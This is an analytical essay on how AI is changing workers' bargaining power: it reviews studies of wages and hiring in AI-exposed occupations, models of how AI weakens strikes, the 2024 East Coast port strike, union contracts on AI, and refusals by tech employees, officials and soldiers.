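By 2025, the median wage in the more exposed occupation had fallen 4.9% relative to the less exposed one. The gap was 6.7% in 2024, so it has not widened steadily. In the Revelio data, starting wages had fallen 10.8% by mid-2026, and wages in job ads, which Revelio does not have to estimate, had fallen 8.7%. The later date explains part of the difference between the two sources, since the drop in starting wages works out at about 7.7% for 2025. Starting wages should also fall sooner than the median wage, because employers can offer new recruits less without cutting current employees' pay.

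The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The government estimate uses statistical weights to make more exposed occupations more comparable to less exposed ones. Without the weights, the effect is about a quarter as large but still statistically significant. The Revelio estimate shrinks by more than half if large and small groups of jobs count equally.

The researchers found no detectable fall in employment, but their estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence of stability. Averaged over 2023 to 2025, their figures imply a fall of about 11% in the more exposed occupation, with a margin of error from a 28% fall to a 10% rise. They also cite a 2025 study by Hampole and colleagues that found small overall effects on employment. One reason may be that AI makes firms more productive, so they expand and need more people for the work that remains.

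People in exposed occupations also became less likely to change employers. Before ChatGPT, about 10% of workers moved directly to another job each year. That rate fell by 2.8 percentage points in the more exposed occupation relative to the less exposed one, or 28.8% of its earlier level. The number who left and did not start another job within 90 days did not change significantly.

This drop in mobility matters for bargaining because outside offers can raise the pay of people who stay, as the Danish study of former coworkers found. Workers might also stay because their jobs have improved, but that would be hard to reconcile with falling pay.

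### Why junior positions stand out

By 2026, starting wages had fallen in relative terms by 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones. The 1.8% fall for senior positions was not statistically significant. Rank seems to matter more than age, since junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties. At mid-level, however, the losses were concentrated among people under 40.

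Senior workers also changed employers less often, but their pay held up. AI may have made them more valuable to their existing employers, which would offset the loss of other offers, but the study doesn't test this.

The 10.8% fall in pay for all positions is larger than the fall at any of the three levels. The falls at those levels average about 5% when weighted by each level's usual share of new positions. Overall pay can fall more than pay at each level if firms hire a larger share of juniors, who earn less, but most research on hiring finds exposed occupations taking on relatively fewer juniors. The separate estimates also come from somewhat different samples, which may explain part of the gap. Until the gap is resolved, 5% is a safer guide than 10.8% to how much less a given kind of position pays.

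The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. The first, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), compared more exposed firms with less exposed ones and found that starting pay fell by 6.3% for junior workers and 5.9% for mid-level workers. The 2026 version compares occupations within firms and finds average falls since ChatGPT of 4.2% and 2.5%, respectively.

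### Do workers still leave over low pay?

If employers have gained power over wages, workers should have become less likely to quit when pay is low. To test this, Azar and colleagues link the wages in firms' job ads to the job histories of their workers. They then estimate how strongly departures respond to pay (the separation elasticity) before and after ChatGPT's release.

A firm that expects people to leave may raise pay to keep them, which would make high pay look like a cause of quitting. To avoid this problem, the researchers judge how generously a firm pays one set of occupations by what it pays another.

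Departures became less responsive to pay after 2022 at every level of seniority, and the change was largest in the most exposed occupations. The researchers double the separation elasticity to get η and use the monopsony formula to calculate the markdown. The table divides workers into fifths by exposure. Its last column uses the same formula to show how much pay would have changed if workers had kept adding the same amount to revenue.

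| Average exposure | η before | η after | Markdown before | Markdown after | Implied change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 3.7 | 2.7 | 26.7% | 36.9% | −7.4% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 25.0% | 37.9% | −9.4% |
| 57% | 4.6 | 2.9 | 21.9% | 34.8% | −9.6% |
| 65% | 5.3 | 3.2 | 18.9% | 30.9% | −9.2% |
| 84% | 10.3 | 5.9 | 9.7% | 17.0% | −6.2% |

In the most exposed fifth, η falls from 10.3 to 5.9 and the markdown rises from 9.7% to 17%. A worker who produces $100 of value an hour would be paid about $85 instead of $91. Before ChatGPT, these workers were by far the most ready to leave a firm that paid badly, and they still are the most ready, but by a smaller margin.

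The markdowns are calibrated from the estimated elasticities, using a formula that the German minimum wage evidence gives reason to doubt. The researchers also acknowledge that weaker demand for exposed work would produce the same pattern. If fewer firms want copywriters, a copywriter with low pay has fewer jobs to move to, even if her employer has gained no other power over her.

The markdown rose most, in proportion to its earlier level, in the most exposed fifth, but it started so low there that the implied loss of pay (last column) is the smallest of the five groups. Taken literally, the formula therefore can't explain why pay in exposed occupations fell behind pay elsewhere, though weaker demand could. η also fell in all five groups, which suggests that part of the change came from a job market that had cooled for everyone.

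### Fewer young workers, but similar pay

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

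Employment of young people fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's AI, Claude, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI substitutes for some workers and complements others.

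However, the study's pay findings conflict with those of Azar and colleagues. Base pay followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, and young recruits' starting pay had no clear link to exposure. Older recruits' starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Pay did grow more slowly in exposed jobs among people who stayed with their employer, but the difference was small.

The payroll data record what firms actually paid but leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a larger part of pay in many exposed professions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare pay across the firms in their sample, while Azar and colleagues compare occupations within a firm. Advertised wages also fell, so Revelio's method of estimating pay can't be the whole explanation. Running the within-firm comparison on payroll records would be a good way to settle the matter.

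The studies agree more about movement between jobs. In the payroll data, young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their employers, and the drop was at least as large as among young workers in the least exposed occupations. Firms also hired fewer young workers into the most exposed occupations, so the most likely explanation is a shortage of openings.

It is unclear how far the 19% figure applies outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in ADP's payroll data, but only about 2 points behind in a large Census Bureau survey. In professional, information and financial services, which overlap heavily with the industries Azar and colleagues study, the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey.

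Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, which also complicates the comparison. By mid-2026, the payroll gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 18 points in the researchers' main sample, but only 9 after controlling for the share of workers with degrees. The smaller figure is a better estimate of AI's effect if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but the larger one is better if AI hurts graduates because it can do what they learned in college.

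### Interest rates or remote work?

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, which sells AI, blame interest rates for the fall in young people's employment. They find that job ads in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. In software engineering and customer service, almost half of the fall in young people's employment had happened by June 2023. Few firms could have reorganized their work around a new chatbot so quickly. Even in late 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

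They also show how a hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and firms stop hiring for a year but dismiss nobody, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

The timing is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the first part of the decline, but interest rates explain the later part less well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening through June 2026, long after rates had peaked. Occupations that are sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, also tend to have low AI exposure, and controlling for this sensitivity leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged. (Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020, so it may miss how the latest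 increases affected office work.)

The payroll researchers acknowledge that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and that some decline was likely afterward. From the mid-2020 peak, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell about 30 points relative to the least exposed, but about 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that if AI were having an effect, pay should generally move as well as employment. But a fall in pay would not prove that AI was responsible, because higher interest rates also reduce demand for workers. The strongest evidence against interest rates as the cause of the pay gap comes from Azar and colleagues, who compare jobs within the same occupation. They find that pay still fell behind in jobs more exposed to AI after controlling for every change that affected an occupation nationally in a given year. Interest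 rates could explain this only if their effect on specialties within an occupation varied with each specialty's exposure to AI.

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation for junior workers' losses. It makes new staff harder to supervise and train, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million hires and 407 million job ads in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Occupations better suited to remote work also tend to be more exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings).

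When Lambert and Schindler consider AI alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure is associated with a fall of 1.3 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. Once they include remote work, this shrinks to 0.4 points, while the effect of remote work falls only from 1.7 to 1.4 points. Among firms with a similar mix of occupations, those that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than those that did not.

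Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as their payroll data allowed and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the results disagree because of differences in the data. Payroll records show workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler infer seniority from job titles and past experience.

The evidence on pay conflicts as well. Lambert and Schindler find that the gap between senior and junior starting pay widened in occupations suited to remote work, but not in those exposed to AI. This casts doubt on the finding that AI exposure hurt junior pay most. It casts less doubt on the finding that pay in exposed occupations fell overall, because Azar and colleagues control for remote work and get nearly the same estimate without that control. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labor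 market.

### Workers who actually use AI

Exposure ratings show what AI could do, but not whether anyone uses it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of AI use in Denmark to government records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers said the tools made them more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, adoption had no measurable effect on earnings or hours for individual workers or whole workplaces, and the study rules out effects larger than 2%.

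This is good evidence that using a chatbot had not changed people's pay much by then, but it is weaker evidence about bargaining power. In the Nash account, merely having the option to use AI lets firms pay less. If that is right and every firm in an occupation gained the option, users and nonusers would lose alike, and comparing them would show no effect. Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI can detect such a loss, but it also picks up anything else that happened to the exposed occupations. The Danish results also stop before 2025 and 2026, when the American data show the largest falls in starting pay.

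Azar and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on the use of AI. They divided jobs at each firm by whether anyone in them listed generative AI skills on a professional profile. In both groups, pay fell more in jobs more exposed to AI, but this effect was more than two and a half times as large where someone listed such skills. The smaller effect elsewhere could come from a threat that employers had not carried out, or it could have nothing to do with AI. Workers who listed AI skills had starting pay 8 to 9% higher than similar colleagues, even though starting pay fell in jobs where these skills became more common. Learning to use AI might therefore help one worker get ahead of her colleagues without protecting the group. Alternatively, the most capable workers may have been the first to list the skills.

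### From wage data to bargaining power

Pay can fall in relative terms without anyone getting poorer. If pay after inflation rises by 5% in less exposed occupations and stays flat in exposed ones, exposed workers fall behind by 4.8%, almost exactly the gap in the government data. The comparison could also understate the harm if workers shut out of exposed occupations hold down pay elsewhere, narrowing the gap.

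Output, employment and wages rose substantially in the sectors most exposed to generative AI, according to a study described in ProMarket that used records covering more than 95% of American employers from 2017 to 2024. The gains began well before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have caused all of them. They are compatible with the findings of Azar and colleagues, because a bank can raise its average pay while its clerks fall behind its other staff.

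None of these studies includes data on negotiations, so lower starting pay could mean that employers used AI as a threat, that they needed fewer people, or that applicants had fewer offers from other firms. Only evidence of the first would directly test the bargaining models, although the other two would also leave workers with less leverage. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need records of what workers asked for, what employers offered, and whether AI could have done the work at the time.

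## Strikes and unions when AI can keep the work going

Workers bargain as a group by stopping work together, and the force of a strike depends on how much production falls when everyone leaves. AI that keeps production going can weaken a strike without lowering anyone's wage, because a wage depends on what one more worker adds. Wage studies may not show this loss of bargaining power because they track what individual workers earn.

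Suppose 100 workers in a workshop each make one unit a day. If one of them quits, output falls by one unit, but if they all strike, it falls to zero. Then the owner installs AI that makes 900 units a day by itself. Each worker still makes one unit and can earn as much as before, but a strike now stops only 10% of production.

Suppose each unit sells for $100, each worker earns $70 a day, and the owner pays $2,000 a day in rent and loan payments. Before the AI arrives, his profit is $1,000 a day, and a strike turns that into a loss of $2,000. He has to settle before his money runs out. With AI that costs $60,000 a day to run, his profit is $31,000, and a strike cuts it to $28,000. The strike costs him $3,000 a day in both cases, so in a bargaining model where only the cost of delay matters, the workers could still get the same wage. But he can now hold out for as long as he likes, while they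 lose $7,000 a day in total wages. Threatening him with a loss of $3,000 a day also won't get them much of what the AI earns, or make him change how he uses it.

### Higher wages, weaker strikes

Across a whole economy, too, wages can rise while the labor share falls, because the average wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labor share. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the falling labor share accounts for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also find that automation that lowers the share further would raise average wages in all 12 rich countries they studied, by about 2.4% in the United States for a 1% fall in the share.

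That figure is less certain than its small margin of error suggests. The formula includes the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the result depends on the unit the researchers use to measure capital. They also assume that technology is driving the labor share down, and say that wages would fall if employers' market power were the cause instead. They warn that even if wages rise, a low labor share could endanger democracy where workers own little capital.

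Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when more AI raises workers' pay. In their model, human work L and AI work Λ combine into total work M, and firms use M together with other capital K to produce output Y:

M^ρ = hL^ρ + βΛ^ρ

Y = K^α × M^(1 − α)

Here β is the share of tasks that AI does, and h combines the share left to people with how much AI helps them. α is the share of income that goes to other capital, and ρ measures how easily AI work replaces human work. Economists usually express ρ as an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which firms increase their use of AI relative to people when AI's relative price falls by 1%.

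Workers as a group receive (1 − α)Y × hL^ρ/M^ρ. If K, L and h stay the same, this is proportional to M^(1 − α − ρ). More AI work increases M, so it raises workers' pay if ρ is below 1 − α and lowers it if ρ is above. This means pay falls when the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work is above 1/α, which is 2.5 if other capital gets 40% of income.

Edhan and Hellman don't discuss strikes, but their equations imply how much output a general strike would stop. Let q be AI's share of all income from work, human and artificial. When people walk out, M^ρ drops to q times its former level, and output drops to q^((1 − α)/ρ) times its former level. The table uses α = 0.4. Its last column shows the share of their income that the owners of capital and AI would lose, after subtracting the wages they don't have to pay strikers.

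| Elasticity of substitution | AI's share of income from work (q) | Wage (100 before AI) | Labor share | Output lost in a general strike | Owners' income lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any above 1 | 0% | 100 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 115 | 30% | 56% | 38% |
| 2 | 90% | 158 | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| 5 | 50% | 84 | 30% | 41% | 15% |
| 5 | 90% | 56 | 6% | 8% | 2% |

With an elasticity of 2, wages end up 58% higher, but a general strike that once stopped all output now stops 12% of it. The owners' loss in dollars still more than doubles, because the economy is about 16 times as large. Workers could therefore still win raises, but they could no longer threaten the owners with ruin. With an elasticity of 5, wages fall too. If the elasticity is 1 or less, people remain essential, and a general strike stops all output no matter how much AI there is.

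*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) uses a related model and concludes that AI would lower wages only if the elasticity were well above standard estimates. But evidence from robots and older software may be a poor guide to AI that can do a whole job. Even if the paper is right about wages, the table shows strikes losing most of their force at an elasticity where wages rise.

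Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines the end point, an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. In the simplest version, output becomes a sum:

Y = A × (Q + human work)

Q is the economy's computing power, and A is the output that one unit of it produces. The formula counts human work as the computing power AI would need to replicate it. People earn A for each unit they save, which makes their wages equal to the output they add. If everyone went on strike, the owners of computing power would lose output worth exactly as much as the wages they stopped paying, so the strike would cost them nothing.

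Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because otherwise a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing in the old way. This argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy can outbid it for. Labor's share of income would still fall toward zero, because computing power grows faster than the population. "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse," Restrepo writes, but in the AI economy nobody would miss us. The remark is about people's sense of purpose, but it also implies that a strike would fail because the economy could run without the strikers.

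### The few people AI still needs

AI can also concentrate leverage in a few workers. If five human inspectors have to check all 1,000 of the workshop's units, they can halt the entire output by striking, including the 900 units that the AI makes.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if, without more of it, the economy would stop growing or the price of that work would soar. Likely examples are energy production, logistics and policing. Other work is supplementary, meaning that growth can continue without more of it. Restrepo's examples include hospitality, design, customer support and judicial work. People may keep some of these jobs permanently because computing power is worth more elsewhere. But a strike in these jobs would not hold up the rest of the economy for long, so workers who keep them could still lose bargaining power.

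How long bottleneck workers stay powerful depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate the last human task when the wage reaches the cost of doing it with AI, and pay doesn't drop suddenly. If nobody yet knows how to automate the task, its workers can earn a large premium, but they lose it all at once when someone finds a way.

Many workers could be in this position for a while. Edhan and Hellman treat a job as a bundle of core tasks and assume that it needs a person until AI can do all of them. If tasks are spread randomly across jobs and each job has ten core tasks, 65% of jobs still need a person when AI can do 90% of all tasks, and fewer than 10% do when it can do 99%. Average pay in the remaining jobs can keep rising even as workers' total income shrinks.

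The inspectors could also cost the workshop owner his whole $31,000 daily profit, so he would pay a lot for a machine that lets him stop depending on them. The inspectors may also bargain only for themselves, leaving the other 95 workers with a strike that stops 10% of output. A union that includes both groups could call a joint strike.

### The port strike of 2024

Ports are a good example of bottleneck power. On October 1, 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, began its first coastwide strike since 1977. The strike shut down container shipping on the East and Gulf coasts for three days, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*.

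OPB's *Ports' strike ends, as dockworkers reach agreement on wages* (2024) reports that the union had asked for raises of 77% over six years and a ban on all port automation. The day before the strike, the employers offered nearly 50%. The two sides settled on 62%. Under USMX's *Master Contract* between the union and the employers' alliance, the top hourly wage rises from $39 to $63 by October 2029.

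The Conference Board, a business research group, estimated that a week-long port strike would cost the economy $540 million a day, according to NTD's *Port Strike Ends as Union Reaches Tentative Agreement*. Fortune (2025) puts the number of strikers at 45,000, which makes the cost $12,000 a day per striker. A dockworker on the old top rate earned $312 for an eight-hour day. Labor Notes counts only 20,000 strikers, which would raise the cost per striker to $27,000 a day. Much of the cost would have fallen on cargo owners and their customers, so these figures overstate the pressure on the port employers.

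The strike settled pay but left automation unresolved until January 2025, when the two sides reached a deal a week before the union could have struck again. Employers still can't install equipment that works without any human involvement, and an arbitrator resolves disagreements about new technology. Fortune's source says ports got more freedom to modernize in return for hiring workers when they do. The union's leverage at the docks and national politics both influenced the outcome. President Biden declined to use his legal power to intervene in the strike, and the union's president gave Donald Trump full credit for the January agreement.

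Most of the dispute was about semi-automated cranes. These move containers part of the way by themselves, while workers watching a video feed control the lifting and placing. One person can now handle several cranes, whereas each used to need at least one operator. A union leader quoted in Recycling Today said that the machines do 95% of their work automatically. The employers replied in USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that one terminal nearly doubled its volume after installing such cranes, and that hours worked rose just as much. If so, the cranes let that terminal handle more containers but saved little labor per container.

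A union's leverage depends less on hours worked than on whether the port can run during a strike. Labor Notes, which supports unions, reports that employers want automation partly to weaken strikes. The ILA has said it is fighting both to save jobs and to keep its members essential to the ports. A strike can still stop semi-automated cranes as long as they need people to lift and place containers, but the employer needs fewer managers or replacement workers to restart them.

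The new contract requires one extra job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use. At a terminal in New Jersey, the new workers will maintain the equipment instead of operating it. A crane stops at once without an operator but can probably run for some time without maintenance. The rule may therefore protect members' incomes better than it protects their power to strike.

Dockworkers also receive "container royalties", payments based on the tonnage of cargo. The union first negotiated these in 1960 to compensate members for the work they lost to shipping containers. More recently, employers had kept half of the royalties above a tonnage limit, but the new contract gives workers the full amount again. The royalties give dockworkers a share of the gains from machines, which the workers in the workshop example could not get from their wage alone. But the union has to defend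 the royalties each time the contract expires. The current contract expires in September 2030, and the union's ability to keep them will depend on how well the ports can run without its members by then.

On the West Coast, a different union agreed to let employers automate. *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025), published by the employers' group PMA, quotes contract language that bars the union from interfering with labor-saving devices. Only West Coast ports have fully autonomous cranes, and at one terminal in Long Beach, autonomous cranes and trucks have entirely replaced human operators. A strike there would be a better test of whether machines can keep a port open than the 2024 strike, which closed the ports.

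### What unions have won on AI

Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and brought much of the entertainment industry to a halt. Michigan Public (2023) reports that 99% of those voting approved the resulting contract, which set rules for AI. Writers may use AI, but studios can't require them to. Studios must tell writers when material they give them was made with AI, and can't use AI to undermine writers' claims to credit. The contract also set minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms.

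In the next round of negotiations, the writers reached a deal within weeks and without a strike, according to Fortune (2026). The deal raises most minimum pay by a total of 10.5% over four years. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract* reports that it keeps the 2023 rules on AI and requires studios to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work for training AI. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary of the contract fairly light on AI. The union's president said in its announcement of the vote that the industry was contracting (WGA, 2026). Having fewer shows and jobs makes a strike less damaging to studios and riskier for writers, so the modest terms don't show that AI had weakened the union.

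Actors got a stronger rule on replacement in 2026. Producers may use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital avatar, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The union expects this wording and an arbitration clause to limit AI performers to a few unusual cases, but that will depend largely on how arbitrators interpret "significant". The directors' contract requires studios to pay for training in AI and to meet with the union if they license its members' work to train AI, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*.

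Some of these rules give workers more leverage than others. Credit and payments for training data protect income and reputation, but they don't make a studio need writers during a strike. Minimum staffing and limits on AI performers give workers more leverage because they keep people in the production process. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. If a studio outside the agreement can make popular shows with AI, viewers will switch to those shows during a strike.

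Office workers face a slower version of the same problem. Nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University belong to a union that says AI is shrinking their numbers. Deminne (2026), in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*, reports that the union calls this "passive automation" because it happens without mass layoffs. If an employer uses AI instead of replacing people who leave, no single decision gives the remaining workers an obvious reason to strike. By the time they do strike, there may be too few of them to stop much work.

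Fear of replacement could help or hurt unions. It gives workers more reason to want a contract that limits AI, but it also makes them less confident that a strike would succeed, and someone who expects to lose her job soon has less reason to pay union dues. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) reports that members of the New York Times Guild rallied in May 2026 for AI protections, along with better pay and guaranteed hybrid work. The dockworkers also struck partly over automation. Both groups already had a union, so these cases can't show whether fear leads non-union workers to organize.

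### Did policy or technology weaken American workers?

Bivens and Zipperer (2024) of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports unions, argue in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* that the debate puts too much weight on technology. They blame the weak position of American workers since 1979 on political choices to let employers fight unions, leave the federal minimum wage unchanged for long periods and tolerate high unemployment.

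Their best evidence comes from times and places where technology advanced and workers still did well. In the late 1990s, the internet spread and productivity grew quickly, yet low unemployment brought most workers healthy raises. After the pandemic, many people feared that robots would take low-paid jobs, but a tight labor market raised pay for young workers without degrees. Since 2000, employment has dropped sharply among Americans who finished high school but not college, while it has not done so in other large rich countries, which have access to the same technology.

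Bivens and Zipperer also describe a tracking device in long-haul trucks. Trucking companies first installed it to check that drivers rested, and now use it to avoid paying them for time when the truck isn't moving. Drivers could use the same device to prove that they spend hours waiting at ports and to argue that they deserve pay for it. Bivens and Zipperer think the powerful Teamsters union of the 1950s would have rejected the employers' use of it. In their view, whom a technology helps depends on the balance of power.

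This is a good case that policy mattered, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of automation's effect on inequality suggest that technology did too. Bivens and Zipperer object that research blaming technology usually assumes employers have no special power. That objection is weaker here because Acemoglu and Restrepo's model allows for rents. The effects of policy and technology can also combine, as in the German study where robots seemed to increase employers' power only in places with weak union coverage.

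The bigger difficulty is that this history may not apply to AI. In every case that Bivens and Zipperer describe, employers still needed large numbers of people, so a change in the law or a fall in unemployment could restore workers' leverage. The Teamsters could have refused the tracking device because freight didn't move without drivers. They would have had much less power over a company with driverless trucks, even under the same labor law. Bivens and Zipperer accepted in 2024 that AI might be the first technology to harm most workers, but said there was no evidence of this yet. The later findings on pay in occupations exposed to AI are some evidence, though researchers still dispute them.

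The Economic Policy Institute continues to put bargaining first. Its *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) said that unions had already won limits on surveillance and protections against job loss, and called for laws that make it easier to organize. Such laws would most help workers whose employers can't yet run without them. Those workers could strike now to win rules on staffing and automation that they may not be able to win later.

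## Refusal by employees, officials and soldiers

The leader of a firm or a state can do very little alone. A chief executive who wants to sell a targeting system needs engineers to build it, and a president who wants to clear a square of protesters needs police officers to do it. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly, tell a journalist or resign. People who refuse an order usually want to stop what it would do, rather than get better terms for themselves as strikers usually do. If AI can carry out the order instead, their refusal may not stop it.

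### When refusal works

A refusal does little to hinder a leader if somebody else will do the job. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him and sent the army in anyway, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison.

Refusing an order becomes safer as more people refuse. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this can work in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a group of ten police officers, the first might refuse an order whatever the others do, the second only if one other has refused, the third only if two others have, and so on, until all ten refuse. If a machine that always obeys replaced the second officer, the number of refusals would fall from ten to one, because the third officer would see only one refusal and obey, and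 so would the rest. If the machine replaced the tenth officer instead, the other nine would still refuse.

Employees' protests are also more likely to succeed if outsiders learn about the work they object to. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, drawing partly on leaked documents, reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's work for Israel for more than a year, and the company had fired some of them. Within two months of the article, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services.

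AI can weaken all of these conditions. It makes people easier to replace, and it leaves fewer of them to act together or to see what is going on. (Computer systems also keep logs, though, and one remaining employee may be able to leak more than a whole department once could.)

### Protests at technology firms

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone footage, under a program called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce at Google's parent company, signed a letter opposing the project, and about a dozen resigned. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers also refused to build a security feature that Google needed for more sensitive military work. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons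 in February 2025.

The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 worked much faster. The company's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left. OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff, so the threat was about as strong as employees can make. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company surviving. The board they defeated was supposed to be a check on the company's management.

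The campaigns of 2026 have achieved less. Google agreed to supply AI for classified military work despite opposition from its staff. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the former researcher Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside. Senior managers insisted that the company would not give in, and then it quietly signed. *Google-chef lämnar i protest* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a director who had worked on the security of Android phones, resigned in June. The research engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left over the company's current military contracts, not speculative fears about AI.

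*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) summarizes a BBC report that includes interviews with Liguori and several colleagues. The contract allows any lawful government use, and it rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only when they lack appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned in October, said that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them. Liguori said that colleagues feared retaliation and that, in principle, she could not criticize Google for the rest of her life. Google replied that it has safe channels for staff concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

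A tight labor market explains only part of the difference between these cases. American unemployment was just under 4% in both May 2018 and November 2023, but technology firms were hiring eagerly in 2018 and had laid off many people in 2023. A single job offer that covered all of OpenAI's staff protected them. In 2026, AI researchers lost even though they could probably still find work more easily than most programmers.

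Google's alternatives had changed more. Maven needed engineers to build something for the military, so they could refuse to build it. A general-purpose model already exists when the Pentagon asks for it, and most of the people who made it don't have to agree to its military use. Google also had more to lose by refusing, since the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic for rejecting similar terms. Refusing the contract might not have kept AI out of classified work. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies on May 1.

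Resigning has another drawback, which Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice helps explain. Each objector who leaves makes the remaining staff, as a group, slightly more willing to do the work. Some employees have therefore tried to influence events beyond their own firm. In March 2026, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. Smith describes wider campaigns against technology firms' work for the police, immigration enforcement and the Israeli military.

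### When soldiers and police change sides

Governments have sometimes granted the vote in return for military service, but soldiers also have leverage while they serve. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The nonviolent campaigns attracted more people, larger campaigns were more likely to win over soldiers and police, and campaigns that won them over were far more likely to succeed. Some of this last correlation must arise because soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing.

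Whether soldiers defect depends partly on their backgrounds. Theodore McLauchlin argues in *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010) that a ruler who favors one ethnic group can rely on its soldiers but gives soldiers from other groups a reason to desert together. In Bahrain in 2011, most of the protesters were Shia, while the security forces were mostly Sunni and included many foreign recruits. The security forces stayed loyal and put the protests down. Rulers have long looked for forces with few ties to the people they police, and armed robots would have no such ties.

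Defection often removes a ruler without giving power to the protesters. Egypt's army refused to save President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, took power itself, and overthrew his elected successor in 2013. The following month, security forces killed more than 800 people at one protest camp in Cairo, by Human Rights Watch's count. Kevin Koehler and Holger Albrecht, in *Revolutions and the Military* (2021), find that coups during mass uprisings are usually attempts by senior officers to preserve the old order, and that instability and illiberal rule follow more often than democracy.

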